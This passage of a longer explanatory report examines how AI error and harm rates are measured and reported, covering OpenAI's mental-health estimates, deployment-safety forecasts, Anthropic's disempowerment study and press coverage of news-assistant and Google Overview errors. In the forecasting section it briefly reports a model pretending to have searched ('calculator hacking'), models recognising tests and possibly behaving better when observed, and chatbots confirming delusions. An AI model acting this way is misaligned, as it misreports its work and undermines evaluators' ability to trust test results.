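OpenAI's post doesn't give a total number of users. The engineering institution IET reported "over one million people" with suicidal thoughts and put ChatGPT's weekly users at around 800 million. The Australian Psychological Society gives figures of 1.2 million and 560,000, which are OpenAI's percentages multiplied by 800 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026. If the 0.15% share were unchanged, that would be 1.35 million people, but OpenAI gave no new percentages.

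The three rows can't be added together because some users show more than one kind of sign. Between 1.2 million and 3 million people show at least one.

These figures count people in distress, so they are not error rates. A person in the first row may have received an excellent response, a harmful one or anything in between.

The share of users is larger than the share of messages because one message is enough for a user to count. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure requires explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The figures for psychosis and mania use the same description for both units, so they are easier to compare. If the average user sends 24 messages a week (an invented number, since OpenAI gives none), an affected user sends on average about three messages that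 show signs of psychosis or mania (24 × 0.01 ÷ 0.07). If the same messages were spread randomly across users, about 0.24% of users would send at least one, more than three times the published share.

A count of single messages can also miss people at risk. OpenAI says the signs can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

#### False alarms

Detecting rare events is difficult because even a small rate of false alarms can produce as many detections as the real cases do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this when it estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If the true share is θ, the detector catches a fraction r of real cases, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then:

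measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

With a true share of 0.1% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of all detections are false.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It doesn't publish the detector's false-positive rate or the share of real cases it catches, and the true figure depends heavily on both. If the detector catches 80% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.03% of the rest, the published 0.07% corresponds to a true share of 0.05%, or 400,000 people. If it catches only half and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, the true share is 0.12%, or 960,000 people. OpenAI's warning that its initial estimates may change materially seems justified.

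### From a week to a year

A weekly share can't be converted to a yearly one without knowing how often the same people are counted in more than one week. Suppose the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning each week. If that 0.15% is always the same people, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If it is drawn independently at random from all users each week, the yearly share is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52, or about 7.5%.

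The weekly shares add up to 7.8% over 52 weeks. For the cases in between, the share of people affected during the year is 7.8% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs.

| Weeks per affected person | Share of users in a year | People |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 0.78% | 6.2 million |
| 4 | 1.95% | 15.6 million |
| 2 | 3.9% | 31 million |
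| 1.04 (independent weeks) | 7.5% | 60 million |

Neither extreme is likely. Some people are in crisis for months, while others recover or stop using ChatGPT. New users also replace old ones, which raises the number of different people affected in a year. OpenAI could answer most of the question by publishing the share of users who show signs at least once in a month or quarter.

The period also matters when comparing ChatGPT's users with the general population. Surveys often ask whether a person has had suicidal thoughts in the past year, so comparing a yearly survey figure with OpenAI's weekly 0.15% would make ChatGPT's users look far less troubled than they may be. Surveys also include people who never told anyone about such thoughts, while OpenAI can count only users who typed something about them.

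### Responses to people in distress

OpenAI separately estimates that an update to GPT-5 on October 3, 2025 reduced the rate of responses that fall short of its guidelines by 65% in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms, by 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. It doesn't say how common such responses were before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each received one response after the update, 42,000 of them would get an inadequate one in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

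The absolute rates that OpenAI did publish come from tests on conversations chosen because they were likely to draw out bad responses. Each test had more than 1,000 of these conversations. Clinicians also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on challenging conversations.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-case failures before the update | 73% | 23% | 50% |
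| Hard-case failures after the update | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| Reduction on hard cases | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Reduction in real conversations | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Reduction from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

For psychosis and mania, the improvement is 89%, 65% or 39%, depending on which cases are used, who or what judges the responses, and which older model is used for comparison. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the uncertainty is about what counts as a good response.

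OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains many of the same scores and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. But readers can easily miss the warning. heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the update, gives the 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and then applies the hard-case scores to "these conversations", as if GPT-5 had responded properly to only 27% of them. On that reading, about 400,000 people a week would have received a bad response before the update. OpenAI's published data don't support that figure or any other estimate of how many people received bad responses.

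The addendum also gives different scores for self-harm. Failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on conversations about intent and from 19.5% to 11.0% on requests for instructions. These are reductions of 47% and 44%, compared with 61% in the post. The difference may arise because the addendum counts only content that OpenAI's policies forbid, while the post counts any response that falls short of the desired behavior.

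### Hard-case scores and extrapolated prevalence

OpenAI's system cards contain two kinds of safety rate that look similar but measure different things. One, the hard-case score, is the share of acceptable responses in a collection of difficult conversations. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI describes such tests as closer to a "worst case", typically with very long conversations that already contain bad responses from earlier models. These tests help developers find weaknesses and check whether a new model has fixed them, but they can't show how often users encounter a failure.

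Extrapolated prevalence is an estimate of how often a model will fail in ordinary use. For the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model regenerate the last response, and labeled the results with an automatic grader. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. The remaining 0.0466% equals 466 violations per million outputs, or about one in 2,150. OpenAI expects fewer to reach users because the estimate leaves out the other safeguards around the model.

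The unit here is the output, not the user. For a person who receives 100 outputs a week, the weekly chance of at least one violation is about 4.6% if violations are independent. If all the violations go to a few people, the chance for the average user could be as low as 0.05%. People who ask for abusive text probably receive most of it.

The same card also reports tests in which a simulated user tries to provoke violations over a long conversation. OpenAI says it checks whether any response violates its policies, but defines the score as the share of responses that don't. If 99% of responses are acceptable and failures are independent, only 82% of 20-response conversations are free of violations, so it matters whether a reader takes the score as a share of responses or of conversations.

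#### How good are the forecasts?

Reporting four decimal places overstates the method's precision. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared OpenAI's forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. A fivefold error in either direction would put the harassment rate between about 90 and 2,300 per million.

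The forecasts were still much more informative than hard-case scores. Among types of forbidden content whose actual rate changed by at least half, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for hard-case scores. A model can improve on the cases its predecessor got wrong and still get worse at something more common.

The simulation did less well against a forecast that assumed no change. For GPT-5.4, it gave a better forecast than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, it did better in 8. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can identify the categories in advance.

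The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering could reduce. Their sample also excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data, so the rates may not hold for those groups.

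Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models seldom take them for tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, traditional tests would make it seem better behaved than it is.

OpenAI has continued to publish results on hard cases. The safety section in the table of contents of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists tests with challenging prompts and simulated users, but none with representative prompts. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. That is good for people who make such requests, but the result can't be multiplied by the number of users to estimate how many receive unsafe responses.

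### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Counting failures in a sample works only if the sample contains some. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

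Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. A model's responses to the same question vary, so it may refuse nearly every time but still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. They estimate it for each test question, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to a larger number of questions.

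Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. The exponent of ten has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it falls by the same proportion each time the questions become ten times rarer, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The riskiest question in 100,000 would then have about a 1 in 49 chance of producing a harmful answer, although a test that tried 1,000 questions once each might well have found nothing.

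For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests, a simpler statistical method underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

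They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. If question i has elicitation probability p_i, that chance is:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

This is the independence formula with a different error rate for each question, and the unit is now the entire deployment. With 100,000 questions and a 1 in 50,000 chance of error on each, the chance of at least one error is 86%. Forecasts from 1,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

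The chance of at least one case of harassment is practically 100% at any large service. This measure is more useful for failures that are unacceptable even once, such as giving working instructions for a weapon of mass destruction. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than their samples, and they assumed that users' questions would resemble the test questions. People who deliberately attack a model change their questions when the old ones fail, so the true risk could be higher.

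### Conversations that may disempower people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a more gradual kind of harm. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or a user might hand over many of their decisions to Claude. Anthropic published the rates per conversation, some of them on a chart, so the figures for mild and moderate cases are approximate.

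| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severity threshold changes both the ranking of problems and their reported frequency. Distorted actions are the most common problem at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level. About 2.2% of conversations had at least mild potential to distort beliefs, 28 times the share with severe potential.

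The rates of severe cases are also sensitive to small mistakes in classification. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level mistake can cause a moderate case to be counted as severe. If the AI wrongly rated 5% of the moderate cases of belief distortion as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the cases rated severe.

These rates measure potential for harm, and most of the conversations contained no evidence that anyone was harmed. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action they regretted or that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Complaints wouldn't reveal the problem, because users gave conversations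 with moderate or severe potential a higher share of positive ratings than average.

Sharma and colleagues convert the rates to counts for an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and in 300,000 the user would be severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Vulnerability, like the distress in OpenAI's estimates, is a condition of the user and not a fault of the model.

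Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, not people, and did not follow users from one to the next. In a week, the imaginary chatbot would have 532,000 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. These could involve nearly as many people, or fewer than 76,000 if the same users had several such conversations every day.

### A small rate and a large count

People can draw different conclusions from the same result. Anthropic writes that the potential for severe disempowerment occurs "very rarely", but adds that even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people. The magazine Futurism describes the study's figure of 1 in 1,300 as part of "a damning story".

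People who cite a tiny rate argue that nearly all use is harmless and that any product with 800 million users will have large numbers of everything. This is a fair point, and rates are necessary for comparing services of different sizes. If a small chatbot with 8 million weekly users had 40,000 in crisis, its count would be a thirtieth of ChatGPT's 1.2 million, but its share would be more than three times as high.

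A company can lower its rate without protecting anyone. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software, where the potential for disempowerment is close to zero. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If coding conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate of severe belief distortion would fall from 0.076% to about 0.054%, but people asking about their relationships would be no better off.

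One argument for reporting counts is that 1.2 million people a week is too many to dismiss, however small the percentage. A count is the right figure for deciding how many crisis counselors a country needs or how much effort a company should put into its responses. But a count also grows as the product gains users. When ChatGPT went from 800 million to 900 million weekly users, the share in crisis would have had to fall from 0.15% to 0.133% for the count to stay at 1.2 million.

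A count of people in distress also doesn't show how the chatbot affected them. Suppose ChatGPT made matters worse for 0.5% of the 1.2 million, or 6,000 people, and persuaded 2%, or 24,000, to seek help they would not otherwise have sought. If the percentages were reversed, the headline figure would still be 1.2 million. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people without the chatbot, who might talk to a friend, search the web or tell nobody. Neither OpenAI's estimates nor the disempowerment study includes such a comparison.

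Both arguments also require data on severity and exposure. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish a response that omits a crisis line from one that encourages suicide, or a person who sends one message a week from one who talks to ChatGPT for hours every day.

How strongly harm clusters among users is the hardest of these to learn from outside a company. WildChat, the main public collection of ChatGPT conversations, identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about 21% of the conversations. The researchers are cautious even about the per-user results from the remaining data.

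Findings can also weaken when the user is the unit of counting. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) covers 202 conversations by four people, one of whom produced most of the material. Of 67 statistical relationships that appeared significant when every turn counted separately, 35 remained significant when the conversation was the unit and 26 when the user was. Four users are too few for firm conclusions, but a company's sample of a million conversations could have a milder form of the same problem.

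Companies can link conversations to accounts, and the results would affect which safeguards make sense. About 1,140 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. If each came from a different person, the remedy would be better responses to everyone. But if 57 people had 20 such conversations each, Anthropic could do more by noticing when someone keeps returning with the same belief. Its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss this pattern.

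## Press coverage and public estimates of risk

Most people learn about AI errors from the news, and a headline usually has room for only one number. Reporters can change what a number means without changing its value, by attaching it to a different kind of error or a different unit. They can also turn a small percentage into millions of errors by multiplying it by the number of times people use a product.

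### "45% of the time"

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four AI assistants 30 news questions. Journalists rated 2,709 responses on accuracy, sourcing, context and other criteria, and recorded whether any problems were significant or minor. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. The third and last rows below are calculated from the published counts.

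| Significant issues | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with at least one | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Responses with a sourcing issue | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Responses with a factual accuracy issue | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Responses with a context issue | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Average number per response | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

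The EBU (2025) announced in its press release that assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time. The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, used the same phrase. Gizmodo's headline was that assistants get news wrong 45% of the time, and the trade site journalism.co.uk used the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

These reports still counted responses, but they defined an error differently. A response that cited no source could count as having a significant issue even if everything in it was true. Only 20% of responses had a significant accuracy issue, a category that included inaccurate quotations. DW and journalism.co.uk both gave separate figures for sourcing and accuracy further down in their articles, so only people who stopped at the headline would have missed them.

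The "nearly half" headline happens to be true because 48% of responses contained a factual inaccuracy, not because of the 45%. The journalists found significant inaccuracies in 17% of responses and minor ones in another 31%. Counting minor issues of every kind raises the share of affected responses to 81%. A reporter could therefore have chosen 20%, 45%, 48% or 81% while still counting responses.

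The choice of what to count also affects which assistant looks worst. Gemini had by far the highest share of responses with a significant issue, but the lowest share with a significant factual inaccuracy. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT on accuracy is too large to be chance, unless the errors were heavily clustered. But the lead disappears when inaccurate quotations also count, because all four assistants then have error rates between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the overall share of responses with a significant issue would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

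The EBU and BBC report significant problems with quotations in 12% of responses, but that percentage is based only on the 1,053 responses that contained a direct quotation. Such problems appeared in less than 5% of all responses.

MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* describes the 45% as a share of all AI answers "served up to people", but the broadcasters generated the answers for the test. Their questions were fairly close to ordinary use, because they came from real audience searches and the researchers did not select them for difficulty. However, each prompt also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few people would do, and this may have affected the sourcing results. Results also varied by topic. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue,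 compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, kept the separate rates but confused two sets of responses. It reported that 51% of responses had significant issues in an earlier BBC study and "only 37 percent" in the EBU study. The 37% covers only the BBC's share of the EBU study, and the overall figure was 45%. The BBC compared its own results because the other broadcasters had not taken part in the first round. That comparison is also imperfect because it rests on 362 and 237 responses and the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants.

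The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* also has a strong headline, but its text gives both the 45% of responses with a significant issue and the 81% with a problem of any kind. Including both figures takes only a few extra words.

### From nine in ten to millions an hour

Google often puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its search results. The New York Times commissioned the AI startup Oumi to check these answers with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI also uses. According to The Decoder, Oumi examined 4,326 searches and found that Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google changed the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

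The Times combined the 9% error rate with a count of searches. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes its report that Google processes over five trillion searches a year, so that Overviews provide "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million.

This calculation wrongly assumes that every search produces an Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions. The EBU and BBC left Overviews out of their study partly because Google often didn't show one for news questions. Many searches are also just a way to reach a website. If half of all searches produced an Overview and 3% of those Overviews were wrong, there would be about 8.6 million wrong answers an hour. That would still be a very large number, but both inputs are invented, and the published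 analysis didn't measure either one.

Other outlets repeated the calculation with different results. TechSpot used a 10% error rate and arrived at more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gave 225 billion a year, or about 600 million a day. That is half of 9% of five trillion, as if only half of searches produced an Overview. A website's automated summary of Landymore's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale* misreported the five trillion searches as five trillion incorrect answers.

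Headlines on Oumi's list of the coverage used several different units. Ars Technica reported "millions of lies per hour", Der Standard one case in ten, and Times Now thousands of incorrect answers daily. By the Times's arithmetic, the daily figure would be over a billion. The Decoder put the rate in its headline (nine out of ten correct) and the hourly count in the text. Search Engine Land gave the error rates for both rounds, the number of searches and the hourly count, so its readers could redo the calculation. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) warned that the hourly and per-minute figures are difficult to pin down.

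The Decoder reports that Google told reporters the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't represent what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on a corrected version, which Google built from about a quarter of the questions. This is a good reply to the complaint about wrong answers, but it doesn't address the complaint about representativeness, because the corrected version contains the same kind of question.

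#### Correct answers and supported claims

The 91% covers only whether an Overview answered the question correctly, not whether any other facts it mentioned were correct. Oumi also checked each claim against the cited web pages, which supported 67% of claims. Only 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Oumi calls this last group "trustworthy", so 61% of Overviews were not, but its article is titled *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Popular Science's *Study* wrongly described Overviews as "correct and reputably sourced" nine times out of ten, a figure that measures only correctness.

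If unsupported claims occurred independently, two claims per Overview would be enough to bring the share of fully supported Overviews down to 45%. Overviews usually contain more than two claims, so unsupported claims probably cluster in the same Overviews.

Overviews also improved on one measure and worsened on the other. The share of correct answers rose between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, but the share that were both correct and supported by the linked pages fell from about 54% to about 40%. The linked pages failed to support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a reader who clicks on the link can't confirm it.

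The error rate fell by 40% between October and February. The hourly count would have been 86 million at the October rate and 51 million at the February rate. Both counts round to "tens of millions," so a report using that phrase could hardly have shown the improvement.

### Two percentages in one sentence

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 reported a 33% reduction in false claims and an 18% reduction in responses with any error. Quoting only the first figure would have made the improvement look nearly twice as large as quoting only the second. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quoted the whole sentence containing both figures, including the fact that the test used prompts on which users had reported errors. The newsletter writer karozieminski also explained that GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience excludes the questions the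 model got right.

Quoting both percentages still leaves out the starting rates, which OpenAI's announcement did not give. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* gives a medical example of how much this omission can hide. Mammography is said to reduce the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, which means that 3 women in 1,000 die of it instead of 4.

### Trips and lifetimes

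Psychologists have studied how units affect judgment since long before chatbots existed. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. A driver who thinks about one trip at a time may reasonably decide that wearing a seat belt isn't worth the bother.

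Over 50 years of driving, however, an American would make about 40,000 trips. Slovic and colleagues assumed that accidents are independent and used the same formula that converts a sentence error rate to a document error rate. By this formula, the lifetime chance of a disabling injury is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000, or about 33%, and the chance of death is about 1%.

Seventy-nine people, mostly students, saw figures for either the risk of a single car trip or the risk over a lifetime of driving. In the single-trip group, 10% thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

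These differences are large, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice that came with them. The single-trip figures came with a statement that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime figures came with a statement that they were quite important. Slovic and colleagues called the experiment exploratory and had no assurance that the new attitudes would last or change anyone's behavior.

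In a larger, later test, Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups saw or heard messages saying that one driver in three would be seriously injured over a lifetime. The others got a seat-belt message without the risk figures, a message about drunk driving, or no message. In the raw data, 36 of the 179 people in the lifetime groups (20%) reported wearing belts more often than before, compared with 10 of the other 106 (9%).

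The researchers also observed whether participants wore belts. Use rose sharply during the experiment, but they could not attribute the rise to any particular message. They suspected that the experimental situation and their method of observation were partly responsible. The evidence that lifetime figures change behavior is therefore weak. Neither study gave two groups messages that differed only in the unit, so neither tested the unit's effect on its own.

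### Bigger numbers for the same risk

Later experiments isolated the effect of the unit better. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, describe a 1997 study by Yamagishi in which people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice as high. Psychologists call this ratio bias. People focus on the number of deaths and don't adjust enough for the size of the group.

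The bias also affects choices. In a 2006 study by Pinto-Prades and colleagues, people considering a medical treatment accepted up to a 37.1% chance of death when the risk was stated per 100 patients, but only 17.6% when it was stated per 1,000. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which most people preferred 8 chances in 100 of winning money to 1 chance in 10, although 1 in 10 gives better odds.

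Bonner and Newell tested whether changing the time period has the same effect, which is closer to the "per hour" figures for Google. They asked 48 students to rate 11 causes of death from 0 to 25, once with deaths per day and once with deaths per year, about a week apart. The order varied between students. Cancer in Australia, for example, was given as 100 deaths a day or 36,500 a year. The average rating was 13.23 for the daily figures and 14.53 for the yearly ones.

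On average, the students found the yearly figures more alarming for all 11 causes of death, but the effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation. Eighteen of the 48 students found the daily figures more alarming. An earlier study by Chandran and Menon found that "every day" sounded riskier than "every year". Its descriptions gave no figures, only "a significant number of people", so a reader might well take a significant number per day to mean more deaths.

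If these results apply to AI, the Times could have alarmed most readers more by reporting 450 billion wrong answers a year instead of tens of millions an hour. This is a guess, and many people may not distinguish between the two numbers because both are so far outside everyday experience.

#### Percentages and "1 in X"

The best evidence on formats comes from *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021). In one of its preregistered experiments, British participants imagined being given an estimate of their risk of dying from COVID-19 if they caught it. The estimates ranged from 0.1% to 20%. Different groups saw them in different formats and rated them on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", scored from 0 to 100.

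| Format | Average rating compared with a percentage, for risks of 1% or more |
|---|---|
| "x in 100" | about 10 points higher |
| "x in 1,000" | about 13 points higher |
| "1 in x" | about 30 points higher |

The effect of "1 in x" is large, and the formats ranked in the same order at every level of risk. People who saw "5%" might simply have moved the slider 5% of the way along. Freeman and colleagues checked this by giving another group percentages and an 11-point scale, and the ratings differed significantly only for the 20% risk.

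In another of their experiments, people told of a risk of 120 in 1,000 rated it higher than people told of a 12% risk (43.3 compared with 36.2 on the same kind of scale, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how worried they said they would be.

Anthropic gave its estimate of severe belief distortion as 1 in 1,300 conversations. That equals 0.077%, which many readers would probably find less alarming. Both figures are correct, so Freeman and colleagues recommend showing a percentage together with a frequency out of 10,000. People tend to see a risk as higher when it is given as a frequency.

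Frequencies also help when a calculation involves several percentages. Suppose that 5% of an AI scribe's notes contain a serious error, and a checking program flags 80% of the faulty notes and 10% of the sound ones. The share of flagged notes that are faulty isn't obvious from these percentages. But in a thousand notes, 50 are faulty and the program flags 40 of them, and 950 are sound and it flags 95. So 40 of the 135 flagged notes, or about 30%, are faulty.

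Numbers laid out like this are called natural frequencies. They help because every count refers to the same thousand notes, whereas the 80% and the 10% have different denominators. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, physicians who often made mistakes with such percentages did much better when given the same information as natural frequencies. This finding is about accuracy, while Freeman and colleagues measured how large a risk seemed, so a format can make calculation easier and still make a risk look bigger.

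### What people think AI's error rate is

Recent surveys show that most people expect AI to make mistakes, but not how many. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that when people were asked how often generative AI tools make mistakes, 2% answered never, 18% rarely, and 70% sometimes, often or very often. "Often" has no denominator, so one person may use it to mean that one answer in three is wrong, and another to mean that something goes wrong every week.

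Users and non-users were about equally likely to think that AI often makes mistakes. But the odds of thinking so were 4.55 times as high among people who were very concerned about AI as among those who were not, so the answers may partly reflect how people feel about AI in general. Familiarity with the technology also raised the odds, by a factor of 2.64.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. By coincidence, 81% of news responses in the broadcasters' study had an issue of any size, but the unit here is a user over a month. If every user had received 30 responses in that time and errors were independent, an error rate of 5.4% per response would produce the 81%. With 300 responses each, a rate of 0.55% would be enough. Respondents can report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates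 could be much higher.

The EBU and BBC cite a separate BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. Someone could say this and still have seen a wrong answer last month, because questions about trust and about recent errors measure different things.

A survey that asked for a numerical estimate would also have to choose a response format. Freeman and colleagues had people estimate the risk of death for several fictional patients. Estimates were highest when people typed a percentage, lower when they typed a number out of 100, and lowest out of 1,000. This is ratio bias in reverse, because a count out of 1,000 feels large even when it is a small share. People asked how many of 1,000 chatbot answers are wrong would therefore probably give a lower error rate than people asked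 for a percentage.

#### Reactions to warnings

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people the same AI error rate in different units and compared their reactions. The nearest is *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 500 participants. Some saw only a standard disclaimer, while others read cards about the risks of language models. The cards varied in whether they dealt specifically with health and whether they explained why the problems arise.

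The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health lowered it further. But people did not become more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence was higher with the cards than with the disclaimer alone among people who knew more about AI, but lower among people who like analytical thinking less. If changing the unit of counting works like a stronger warning, it might also lower trust in AI without helping people decide when to use it.

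Applying the older research to AI is an inference that calls for caution. The experiments mostly concerned death, while most chatbot errors are minor. A car trip is also a more familiar unit than a claim, since few people know how many claims a chatbot's answer contains. People's own experience of chatbots may also affect their estimates of risk more than a published rate does. Still, ratio bias has appeared with diseases, treatments and lotteries, so it probably applies to AI error rates too.

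### Which number a reader needs

Critics of large counts have a good case, because people cannot work out their own risk from a count without a denominator. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* makes this point about a British health service web page, which says that breast screening saves around 1,300 lives a year but does not give the share of women who benefit. The article also says that such counts can be perfectly reasonable for policy makers comparing screening programs.

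Small percentages can also mislead. Ninety percent accuracy sounds like a good grade, and a single car trip is so safe that a seat belt can seem pointless. Slovic and colleagues thought that drivers and safety officials were each right "with some justice", because drivers were thinking about one trip and officials about a whole population. Similarly, a 9% error rate is useful to someone deciding whether to believe one AI Overview, and an hourly total of errors could be useful to a regulator deciding whether Google's errors deserve attention.

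The main problem with the hourly error total for Google is its uncertain inputs. A regulator would need to know the share of searches that produce an Overview, the error rate on ordinary questions, and how many of the errors matter. Google could publish the share of searches now. Until someone measures the other two, "tens of millions" is a rough upper estimate, though most outlets presented it as a finding.

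The lifetime figure for seat belts describes one person's risk from a habit, which neither the rate per answer nor the world total does. The equivalent for Overviews is the number of wrong answers one person sees over time. Someone who reads five a day, with 9% of them wrong, would see a wrong answer about every other day, or some 160 a year. At an error rate of 3%, it would be about 55 a year. A person deciding whether to keep relying on Overviews would probably learn more from a yearly count like this than from either 91% or 51 million.

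## What buyers of AI systems test and what they need to know

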